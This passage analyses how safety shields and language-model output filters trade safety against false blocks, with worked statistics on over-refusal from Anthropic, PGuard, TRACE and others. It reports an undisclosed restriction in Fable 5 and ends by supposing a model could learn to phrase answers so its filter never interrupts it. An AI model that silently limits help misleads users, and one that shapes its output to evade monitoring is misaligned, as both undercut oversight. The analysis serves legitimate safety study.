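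The safety margin comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past errors to bound the next one. For example, if the system has recorded 99 prediction errors and the next error may exceed the bound with a 2% chance, the bound is the 98th smallest error. This works if the next error occurs under the same conditions as the earlier ones. Friction can change, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the bound as new errors arrive.

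When the robot comes close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and gives each a score:

score = predicted safety margin − 2LΓ

Here Γ is the current error bound and L limits how quickly the margin can change with the state. With L = 1, a predicted margin of 0.3 metres and an error bound of 0.1 metres, the score is 0.1 and the action counts as safe. If a slippery floor raises the bound to 0.2 metres, the score falls to −0.1. The shield chooses at random among the safest actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score.

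Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the average share of steps with a safety violation, assuming the error bound holds as often as intended. With a 2% failure setting and a safe action available at every step, the limit is 2%, which permits an average of 20 violations per 1,000 steps. The limit rises if safe actions are sometimes unavailable.

The tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from high-risk actions. Test conditions included extra obstacles and values of friction, mass and other properties outside the training range. The combined method generally balanced return and violations better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true values of the hidden properties. Two of the six also kept violations low but earned less reward. The full safety check ran on about 7% to 29% of steps, and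 episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute than with the underlying learning algorithm alone. With only three training runs per method, small differences in return could be due to chance.

### Stop, fall back or let the action pass

Designers also have to choose what happens when a shield or rule can't tell whether an action is safe.

| Situation | Response | What the response puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
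| No hand-built rule applies | The action passes. | Safety |
| TCAS II or ACAS X detects no conflict | The pilots continue as before. | Safety, if the system missed a conflict |
| A realizable shield rejects an action | The shield substitutes an action that meets the requirement. | Reward, and safety if the model or sensors are wrong |
| Fear Field's prediction was wrong | The shield keeps the robot farther from danger. | Reward |
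| The shield by Kwon and colleagues finds no safe action | The shield carries out the action with the highest score. | Safety |

Stopping usually reduces reward, and it protects the system only if standing still is safe. A warehouse robot can normally stop, but a car on a railway crossing should not, and an airliner in flight can't. A fallback designed for the system may be safer than stopping, but it can also lose a lot of reward. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues cite a drone whose recovery policy turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, which may prevent a worse accident but ends the flight.

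Letting an action pass preserves reward when the action is harmless but leaves the system unprotected when it isn't. If an unnecessary stop loses 1 unit of reward and an accident loses 500, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of an accident is above 1 in 500. But nobody may have a good estimate of that chance in a situation the designer never considered. The designer can still compare the loss from a needless stop with the loss from the worst accident, and choose a default for each kind of action. Letting a robot continue slowly across an empty room may be reasonable even when its model is uncertain, but letting it continue at full speed near people is not. A guardrail that can't classify a specialist's question involves a similar choice, since refusing makes the system less useful and answering could cause harm.

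## How often output filters block harmless answers

An output filter on a language model blocks an answer when a classifier's score for harm is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built around its Claude models to stop them from helping with chemical weapons and similar threats. Each system uses two language models trained as classifiers, one to check the user's request and one to check the answer as it is being written. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as an estimate exceeds a set threshold.

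A harmless answer therefore has to stay below the threshold at every token. If an answer begins with the effects of a nerve agent and goes on to first aid, the classifier could stop it before it reaches the first aid. Longer answers also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system. One of its classifiers is trained with its scores averaged over a window of neighbouring tokens, so a single token with an unusually high score is less likely to get a whole answer blocked.

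### Deriving the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad the two kinds of mistake are. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful. L(harm) is the loss from letting a harmful text through, and L(block) is the loss from blocking a harmless one. Correct decisions have zero loss.

Blocking the text has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L(block), and letting it through has an expected loss of p × L(harm). Blocking is better when the second figure is larger, which is the case when

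p > L(block) / (L(block) + L(harm))

If a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a false block, the filter should block any text whose probability of harm is above 0.001. Of every 1,000 texts at that threshold, on average one is harmful and 999 are harmless, and blocking them all causes the same loss as letting them all through. A filter against very serious harm will therefore block many harmless texts even if its probability estimates are accurate. The designer sets how cautious the filter is by choosing the losses, much as the designers of ACAS X did when they set the penalty for an alert.

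The loss from a false block varies with the question. A student who can't get an answer about homework can look it up elsewhere, but someone who has just spilled acid on their skin needs the answer at once. If a false block is ten times as bad as before, the blocking threshold rises to about 0.01. The loss from harm varies too. The guardrail in *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, accepts a separate threshold for each category of harm, so an operator can set a lower one for weapons than for insults.

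### Why the scores must be calibrated

The formula requires a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. A classifier is *calibrated* if each score matches the actual frequency of harm among the texts that receive it, so 20% of the texts scored at 0.2 are harmful. A classifier can rank texts perfectly from least to most harmful and still be badly calibrated.

One common cause is that harmful texts make up a larger share of the training data than of the texts in actual use. Suppose half of the training texts were harmful, but only one text in 10,000 is harmful in actual use. In the training data, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is harmful. In actual use there are 9,999 harmless texts for every harmful one, so the odds for the same text are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.0009. That is just under the threshold of 0.001, so the filter should let the text through.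 The raw score that corresponds to a probability of 0.001 in actual use is about 0.91. An operator who applied the 0.001 threshold directly to the raw score would block many harmless texts.

This correction works only if the operator knows how common harmful requests are and those requests resemble the ones in the training data. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails and found no clear evidence that the scores available from those based on language models are calibrated. Some commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, don't give customers a score.

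Developers can avoid the problem by using measured error rates to set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 5% on single requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On longer WildChat conversations, the filter could raise the model's own false-positive rate by at most half a percentage point.

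A limit of this kind still implies a view about how bad a harmful answer is compared with a false block. A developer who won't accept 1,000 more false blocks to stop one more harmful answer is treating that answer as less than 1,000 times as bad as a false block.

### When harmful requests are rare

Even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false blocks than correct ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The filter would block answers to about 5,000 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones.

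| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | About 5,000 | About 994,900 |

The filter blocks about 5,095 requests, and fewer than 2% of those blocks are correct.

The filter may still be worth having. If a missed harm is as bad as 999 false blocks, letting all 100 harmful requests through would be as bad as 99,900 false blocks. With the filter, the 5,000 false blocks and five missed harms would together be as bad as about 10,000 false blocks. The service is better off with the filter only if a missed harm is more than about 53 times as bad as a false block.

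Catching more harmful requests hardly changes the share of blocks that are correct. If the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, that share would still be about 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would leave 500 false blocks and raise the share to 16%. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from recognising harmless text, and the developers of Anthropic's filters put a good deal of effort into this.

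### Anthropic's filters on real traffic

Sharma and colleagues designed the first version of the Constitutional Classifiers to resist attacks, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They call this rate impractically high, and later versions refused much less.

| System | Harm it covers | Effect on Claude traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% refused |
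| Improved 2025 version | Chemical weapons | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Improved 2025 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | False-positive rate of about 1.74% |
| 2026 successor | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% flagged |

The classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes to fit a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. To reduce refusals, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the permitted part of the list, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. They also found that adding every successful automated attack to the training data made the classifiers refuse too much, so they selected the attacks more strictly. They could also balance the attacks with a similar number of harmless questions on the same subjects, such as what sarin gas is or whether international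 law bans chemical weapons.

The 0.38-point increase was measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Because that count is so small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The filter also covered only chemical weapons. The rate for the wider set of weapons was 1.74%, more than four times as high, which suggests that each added subject adds false blocks.

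Some of these blocks occur because the classifiers correctly follow their instructions. They must flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, because attackers can use codes to hide harmful requests. A novelist who teaches the model an invented language would therefore set off a filter that was working as intended. In the terms used earlier for shields, this loss comes from the requirement, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't remove it.

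The filter also uses computing power on every conversation, including harmless ones. The improved 2025 version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### How the successor reduced both costs

Cunningham and colleagues report that their 2026 system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a *shadow deployment*, in which a filter scores real conversations without blocking any of them. That is about 500 flags per million conversations, compared with 3,800 extra refusals at the earlier rate of 0.38%.

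The two rates measure slightly different things. Some of the 500 flagged conversations may have been harmful, and the model would have refused others even without a filter, so the filter adds false blocks to at most 0.05% of this traffic. The two systems also guarded different models at different times, so changes in the models or in what people asked could explain part of the improvement.

The new design checks suspicious conversations twice. In an intermediate version, a first classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a second, more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage used some extra computing time but didn't block the user. If the first classifier had blocked conversations by itself, the service would have refused about one in ten.

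This arrangement also uses less compute than running the second, better classifier on all traffic. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, so running the first on all traffic and the second on a tenth of it used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much.

In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the language model has already computed while writing its answer. The second stage combines such a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues put the total computation at less than a fortieth of what their single large classifier needed, which was about 50% more than the earlier two-classifier design needed. If that earlier design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one adds roughly 1%.

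*PGuard* describes a similar two-stage test on answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The first stage flagged 0.215% of answers. A second guardrail reviewed only those and reduced the share blocked to 0.056%, or 16 answers. It therefore removed about three quarters of the blocks while checking about one answer in 500. The second stage can't catch harmful answers that the first misses, so developers usually want a sensitive first stage, which leaves the second with more false alarms to clear.

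### Prompts that only sound dangerous

Random traffic contains few of the harmless requests that filters tend to misclassify, so researchers collect them in benchmarks. The two best known are XSTest and OR-Bench.

Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest by hand. They fall into ten types, each designed to make a cautious system refuse. One type uses words with two meanings, like "kill" in the programmer's question mentioned earlier. Others use figures of speech, ask about violent events in history or ask for private facts about fictional characters. XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts that resemble the harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a person. Without these, a system that answers everything would get a perfect score.

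OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts. One language model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote them as requests that sound harmful but aren't. Several other models checked the results and discarded those that still seemed harmful. This produces far more variety than people could write by hand, but whether a prompt counts as harmless then depends largely on the checking models.

A false-positive rate on either benchmark measures performance on difficult cases, not the share of ordinary requests a filter would block. Suppose 1% of a service's harmless requests sound dangerous, and the filter blocks 10% of those and 0.01% of the rest. It would block 10% of a benchmark made up entirely of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but only about 0.11% of the service's harmless requests. In a toxicology laboratory where half of the harmless requests sound dangerous, it would block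 about 5%.

### Benchmark rates and traffic rates in PGuard

*PGuard* reports rates for the same guardrails on both kinds of data. Its new guardrail reads the internal activations of the language model it protects, as Anthropic's probes do, while most of the others are separate models. The table gives the share of answers each guardrail flagged, using the version of the new guardrail with the lowest average rate on the two benchmarks.

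| Guardrail | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 0.38% | 0.24% | 0.35% | 1.43% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 0.76% | 0.13% | 0.12% | 1.94% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.71% | 1.25% | 0.15% | 4.16% |
| PGuard | 1.38% | 7.02% | 0.14% | 5.16% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 21.75% | 1.01% | 1.15% | 10.42% |
| NExT-Guard | 58.40% | 29.87% | 0.43% | 8.10% |

NExT-Guard shows the difference between ordinary and difficult text most clearly. It flagged fewer than one in 200 answers on Alpaca but more than half on XSTest. A developer who tested it only on everyday instructions would not have seen how often it flags answers on difficult text.

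The two benchmarks give different results. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B flagged about 22% of XSTest answers and 1% of OR-Bench answers, while the PGuard guardrail did worse on OR-Bench. A filter can handle one kind of misleading prompt well and another badly, so its over-refusal rate depends heavily on which kinds the testers included.

Three of the six guardrails flagged more answers on WildChat than on either of the difficult benchmarks. *PGuard* treats WildChat as harmless traffic, but the full collection also includes harmful conversations. If any remained in the sample, correct flags on them would be counted as false ones. Real users also write longer and stranger messages than the short, simple instructions in Alpaca. *PGuard* averages the WildChat and Alpaca columns, which hides the difference between these two kinds of text.

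Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, far less than any guardrail in the table flags. The guardrails also have to detect subjects such as hate speech, crime and self-harm, so the comparison is unfair. The PGuard guardrail covers 29 categories of risk. If each category had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the errors were independent, it would flag almost 3% of harmless text.

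Guardrails usually flag requests more often than answers. On WildChat, for example, YuFeng-XGuard-8B flagged 10.3% of requests and 4.2% of answers, and only one of the six guardrails, NExT-Guard, flagged answers more often than requests. An alarming question may get a harmless answer, so a filter applied after the answer is written has more information. Streaming filters also flag fewer answers when they take earlier tokens into account. Versions of the PGuard guardrail that did so flagged about 4.2% to 4.5% of answers on the two benchmarks, compared with 6.4% to 7.1% for versions that scored each position separately.

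### Eighteen guardrails in TRACE

A low false-positive rate means little unless we also know how often the guardrail misses harmful text. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for 18 guardrails. They used 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, taking the harmful ones from one public collection and the harmless ones from WildChat. Four language models, two of them altered to stop them from refusing, wrote answers with their reasoning. Three other models labelled each text as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people labelled the cases in which none of the three could quote evidence for the majority's verdict.

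The guardrails made very different trades. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 flagged a large share of harmless text but missed relatively little harmful text. WildGuard, LlamaGuard-4 and several others did the reverse, which puts WildGuard's low rates in the previous table in a less flattering light. The most balanced results were these:

| Guardrail | Text it checked | Harmless text flagged | Harmful text missed |
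|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts | 9.11% | 9.58% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Reasoning | 15.77% | 13.65% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Answers | 14.76% | 10.60% |

If these error rates applied to ordinary traffic and unsafe answers were rare there, most flags would be wrong. In TRACE, 45% of the answers are unsafe, so 83% of YuFeng-XGuard-8B's flags were correct. If only one answer in 10,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 1,650 would be correct.

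The same guardrail's error rate varied almost a hundredfold between datasets. It flagged 14.76% of harmless answers in TRACE, 4.16% in WildChat and 0.15% in Alpaca. Many of the harmless answers in TRACE are probably replies to harmful prompts, including refusals that mention the dangerous subject while declining to help. Blocking a refusal does the user little harm, because the user gets a refusal either way. The TRACE rate therefore probably overstates the loss to people with innocent questions. Some "false positives" may also be cases where the guardrail was right and the three labelling models were wrong.

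A guardrail can err in opposite directions on two benchmarks. ShieldGemma was among the most overcautious guardrails in TRACE, but in tests by Kang and colleagues, its smaller version caught none of the harmful examples about finance or law, and its larger version caught less than 2%. Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails miss harmful text more often than they block harmless text, while Wu and colleagues found the opposite for ShieldGemma. The two tests cover different subjects and may have used different settings, so neither tendency is a fixed property of the model.

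### Who bears the false blocks

False blocks mostly affect people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons filter on 1,000 harmless WildChat queries about chemistry. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the filter blocked another 3.4%. That is about nine times the 0.38-point increase on general traffic, although the two samples came from different services. Sharma and colleagues consider the extra refusals relatively moderate and expect them to decrease as models improve.

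A 3.4% false block rate may not feel moderate to a chemist. If blocks are independent, someone who asks 20 questions a day would get at least one false block on about half of all days. At 0.05%, that falls to about one day in a hundred. This difference is hard to see in an average over all users, because most people never ask about chemistry.

Guardrails also flag harmless text on subjects other than weapons. Wu and colleagues describe harmless questions about investment products that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged as unsafe because it misclassified a general overview of the products as unqualified financial advice. Overall, this guardrail missed harmful text more often than it flagged harmless text, so even a fairly lenient filter can be too strict in a particular field.

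Kang and colleagues built their benchmark around such differences between fields. They collected more than 150 real safety policies from eight areas, including law, finance, education and computer security. For each harmful example, they had a language model write a harmless one on the same topic. They note that the same category of risk can mean different things in different fields. For instance, a privacy violation on social media may have little in common with one in a personnel department. A guardrail trained on one set of rules may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another profession.

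Specialist filters are also hard to test, because harmless examples are scarce and often resemble one another. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, tested a rule-based screen for plans to edit the human genome, and it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. To find the highest refusal rate r that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, one solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of independent tests. With n = 288, r is about 1%. But all 288 plans came from just three templates. If the plans made from one template always stand or fall together, n is 3 and r is about 63%. Ali and colleagues report both figures. The same caution applies to any large benchmark whose prompts are variations on a few patterns.

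An operator could reduce the burden on specialists by considering who is asking. A question about toxins is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a verified toxicologist, so the same threshold would let more of that person's questions through. The operator would then have to verify identities, and a stolen account would become more dangerous.

False-positive rates measured on traffic may also understate the loss. The shielded robot described earlier learned never to propose a speed its shield would block, so it lost half of its available return without a single override. A chemist whose harmless questions are blocked can likewise learn to ask them elsewhere. The measured rate then falls, even though the service has become less useful to the chemist.

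## What happens after a filter flags an answer

A false block costs the user the difference between the answer they would have had and whatever they get instead. A refusal loses the whole value of the answer, while a partial answer or a weaker model's reply loses only part of it. Averaged over all harmless requests, the loss is

loss per harmless request = false-positive rate × value lost per false block

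Suppose a full answer is worth 10 points to the user, a weaker model's answer 8 and a partial answer 5.

| Fallback | False-positive rate | Value lost per false block | Loss per harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1% | 10 | 0.10 |
| Partial answer | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |
| Weaker model | 1% | 2 | 0.02 |
| Weaker model | 4% | 2 | 0.08 |

The filter in the last row blocks harmless requests four times as often as the filter in the first row, but its users lose less.

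A milder fallback also gives the developer a reason to block more. In the earlier example, a missed harm was 999 times as bad as a false block. If rerouting made each false block a fifth as bad, the best threshold would fall from 0.001 to about 0.0002. This calculation assumes the fallback is harmless, but a weaker model can also give a harmful answer. Rerouting protects people only if the weaker model lacks the knowledge to give dangerous answers or has effective safeguards of its own.

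### A guardrail that learns to recover

When a language model is steering a vehicle, a refusal can lose far more than one answer. Pandya and colleagues therefore built ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. Its monitor estimates how close the system will come to failure if it behaves as safely as possible from now on:

V(z) = max over policies π of { min over steps t of ℓ(sₜ) }

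Here z is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and sₜ is the state of the world at step t. The *margin* ℓ is the distance to failure, which is negative once the system has failed. If a car's best route passes half a metre from an obstacle at its closest point, V is 0.5. V is negative if every route ends in a collision, even while the nearest obstacle is still 10 metres away. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more.

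Nobody can compute V exactly over all possible texts, so Pandya and colleagues estimate it with reinforcement learning. They define Q(z, a) as the same quantity when the system first takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible. After each simulated step, training moves Q(z, a) towards

(1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over actions a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

where s′ and z′ are the next state and representation, and γ is 0.99. An ordinary return adds up rewards, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one. Taking the minimum prevents this, because the worst moment of the run determines its value.

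The guardrail uses Q as both the monitor and the recovery policy. If Q is above zero for the agent's proposed action, the guardrail allows it. If not, the guardrail carries out the action with the highest Q instead.

ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned so that its scores for possible next tokens serve as values of Q. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the task. It also required a simulator that reliably reports failures, which many tasks for language models lack. The method has no proof of safety.

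### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the first test, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. The model reads a text description of the scene and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows what happened when each guardrail steered for the whole run. The last column shows conservatism, which is the share of actions the monitor flagged even though the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe afterwards.

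| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed | Recoverable actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 100% |

ReGuard had trained in this simulator with an objective that included reaching the goal. The two GPT models, from 2024 and 2025, had only a prompt. The comparison therefore shows the value of training on consequences more than a limit of large models.

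ReGuard mostly erred by allowing unsafe actions. It detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not save the car.

Pandya and colleagues then put ReGuard around three other language models, so that it took over only when its monitor detected danger. For comparison, they trained a detect-and-refuse guardrail, modelled on Meta's LlamaGuard, to predict whether the next step would be a failure and stop the run if so. This guardrail had the lowest failure rate because a stopped run can't crash, though a real car could still crash after its software refused to steer. It also brought no more cars to the goal than the unguarded models did, while ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

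Adding a recovery policy to the detect-and-refuse monitor hardly helped. One of the policies tested had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered from the start. As a fallback it took over too late, because the monitor looked only one step ahead, and by the time it flagged a problem there was often no room to turn.

The shopping test was much smaller, with only eight starting carts. The agent had to get each cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven carts. The small model from which ReGuard was fine-tuned succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence that the fine-tuning helped.

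In the third test, the guardrail could only advise a driver simulated by another language model. The guardrail's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

| Driver | Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed | Neither | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% | 0.4% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary | ReGuard | 64.2% | 25.4% | 10.4% | 62.1% |
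| Heeds only urgent advice | None | 26.4% | 67.8% | 5.8% | Not applicable |
| Heeds only urgent advice | ReGuard | 41.6% | 57.1% | 1.3% | 72.4% |

With the ordinary driver, failures fell by 29 percentage points but successes rose by only 19. The share of runs that ended with neither a crash nor an arrival rose by the other 10 points, a loss that the failure rate alone does not show.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

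ReGuard reduces the value lost when a guardrail intervenes, while OutGuard, the filter in *Safe responses matter*, is meant to reduce the number of unnecessary interventions. OutGuard protects models that take both images and text, and it is based on the observation that harmful questions often get harmless answers. Of the 2,194 harmful prompts in the paper's main data, 847 led to a refusal or a cautionary reply. An input guardrail that recognised every harmful prompt would block all 847.

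Most tokens in a harmful answer are innocuous, so each of OutGuard's classifiers learns which ones matter. It gives the tokens' activations at one layer, h₁ to h_N, the weights a₁ to a_N, which add up to 1, and classifies the weighted sum

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N

Five commercial language models supplied the training labels by majority vote. They counted refusals and warnings as safe, even when the question was harmful.

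The researchers tested OutGuard on two models, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. The first two rows of the table give error rates on answers. The last row gives the over-refusal rate on the harmless prompts of XSTest, for which the researchers generated matching images.

| Test | LLaVA: harmful missed | LLaVA: harmless blocked | Qwen: harmful missed | Qwen: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data like the training data | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
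| Unfamiliar data | 2.1% | 20.8% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| XSTest | Not applicable | 58.4% | Not applicable | 63.2% |

The paper tested four rival guardrails, one of them also in a retrained version, and they blocked between 71% and 100% of the XSTest prompts. OutGuard blocked the fewest, but still more than half of the harmless prompts. The harmless part of its training data came from ordinary questions about photographs, so it probably included few innocent questions that sound alarming. Broader training data might help more than another change of method.

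Some of the improvement over input guardrails comes from letting the model's own refusals through, which gives users no extra help. The improvement helps users only on harmless questions with useful answers. When OutGuard wrongly flags one of those answers, it blocks the whole answer.

### Rerouting in Claude Fable

Anthropic sends many flagged requests to another model. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that block some requests it expects to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it is much larger than in any earlier launch. The company accepted the false positives so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise classifiers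 would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Without a fallback model, Fable 5 would have had to refuse almost every biology question, and the launch would have been much harder to justify.

A less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line writes the replacement answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Opus 5 answers flagged questions in biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Opus has its own filters, so it may refuse as well. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes those filters as affecting only a narrow set of higher-risk requests.

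A false block can harm the user by more than the difference in quality between the two answers. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the original message may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. For developers who use the model through Anthropic's API, a flag leads to a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those in biology, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

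The losses described so far are for users who know about the switch. At first, Fable 5 did not tell users when it limited its help with some work on developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic, then made the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden fallback can be worse than a refusal, because the user may rely on the weakened answer instead of looking elsewhere.

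### How often Fable reroutes

Anthropic has reported two large reductions since the launch, both from its own measurements. In August 2026, it reported that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* said users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous safeguards.

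Both figures are relative, so the share of requests still rerouted depends on the starting rate. A cut of 85% leaves 1.5% of requests rerouted if the starting rate was 10%, and 0.15% if it was 1%. The August announcement applies the biology figure to all biology-related fallbacks, while the September one applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Someone researching viruses or designing drugs may have noticed little change, because requests on those topics still go to Opus.

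Some of the drop in cybersecurity interventions came from a rule change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. Only the rest can come from a more accurate classifier. Intervention rates can also rise. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding and debugging work.

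### One model under two levels of safeguards

Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Mythos 5.1 comes close to directly measuring how much a filter reduces performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has more permissive ones and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1's underlying abilities without safeguards.

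On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The safeguards were active in the Fable test, and an Opus model completed the tasks they blocked. The loss of 5.1 percentage points would probably have been larger if those tasks had been refused instead of rerouted.

If the difference is not due to chance, it also sets a minimum for how often the safeguards intervened. Each intervention can turn at most one success into a failure, so they must have affected at least 5.1% of the tasks. If Opus solved the rerouted tasks 25 percentage points less often than Mythos would have, the share was about

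5.1 / 25 ≈ 20%

The announcement gives no margin of error for this benchmark, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself. The benchmark may also contain more security-related work than ordinary programming does. Anthropic may have meant to block some of the blocked tasks, in which case that part of the loss is an unavoidable result of the requirement.

Other scores in the same announcement are harder to interpret because the fallback changes from test to test. In OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened, so its score reflects refusal as the fallback rather than the rerouting used in Terminal-Bench.

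### Safe completions

A developer can also train the model itself to answer as fully as is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to comply fully if they judged a request acceptable and to refuse otherwise. It trained GPT-5 to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

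In the reinforcement learning stage, one model scores each answer for safety (s) and another scores it for helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

Detailed instructions for something dangerous might score h = 1 and s = 0, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a safe overview might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the overview.

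This formula gives no reward to an answer with a safety score of zero, however helpful it is, whereas a large enough gain can outweigh a fixed penalty. But a mild violation can still increase the reward. A full answer with s = 0.7 gets 0.7, which is more than the safe overview gets.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. A reasoning model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers to prompts with unclear intent, and the two models were about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious prompts. The safe-completion model's safe answers also scored higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, slightly for harmless and unclear prompts and by more than a full point for malicious ones.

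The largest gain therefore came on prompts where helpfulness matters least, although the grader tended to label unclear prompts malicious. The scoring scale also accounts for part of the gain. A hard refusal scores 1, safety advice that doesn't address the task scores 2, and a partial answer scores 3, so replacing refusals with explanations raises the average even if nobody uses the explanations. Because the helpfulness scores leave out unsafe answers, each model's average covers a somewhat different set of prompts.

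Partial answers can replace full answers as well as refusals. One neutrally worded question asked for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic composition from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 answered in full, while GPT-5 withheld the numbers and referred the user to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data sheets. If the user was planning a licensed display, GPT-5's answer was less useful than o3's. Giving partial answers reduces the value lost each time an answer is blocked, but it may increase the number of harmless questions that get less than a full answer.

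How useful a partial answer is depends on who asked the question. An overview may be enough for a student but useless to a technician who needs one specific number. Yuan and colleagues also used human reviewers, but reviewers grading answers to other people's questions have no task of their own to complete. A user study could measure the loss of usefulness directly by giving people with a real task a refusal, a partial answer or a weaker model's reply, then recording whether they finished the task and how long it took.

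### Whether models train with their filters

A language model might lose less reward to its output filter if it trained with the filter, as the agents in the car-following task did when they trained with their shield. It might learn to begin an answer about a nerve agent with first aid and leave out the chemistry, so that the filter never interrupts it.

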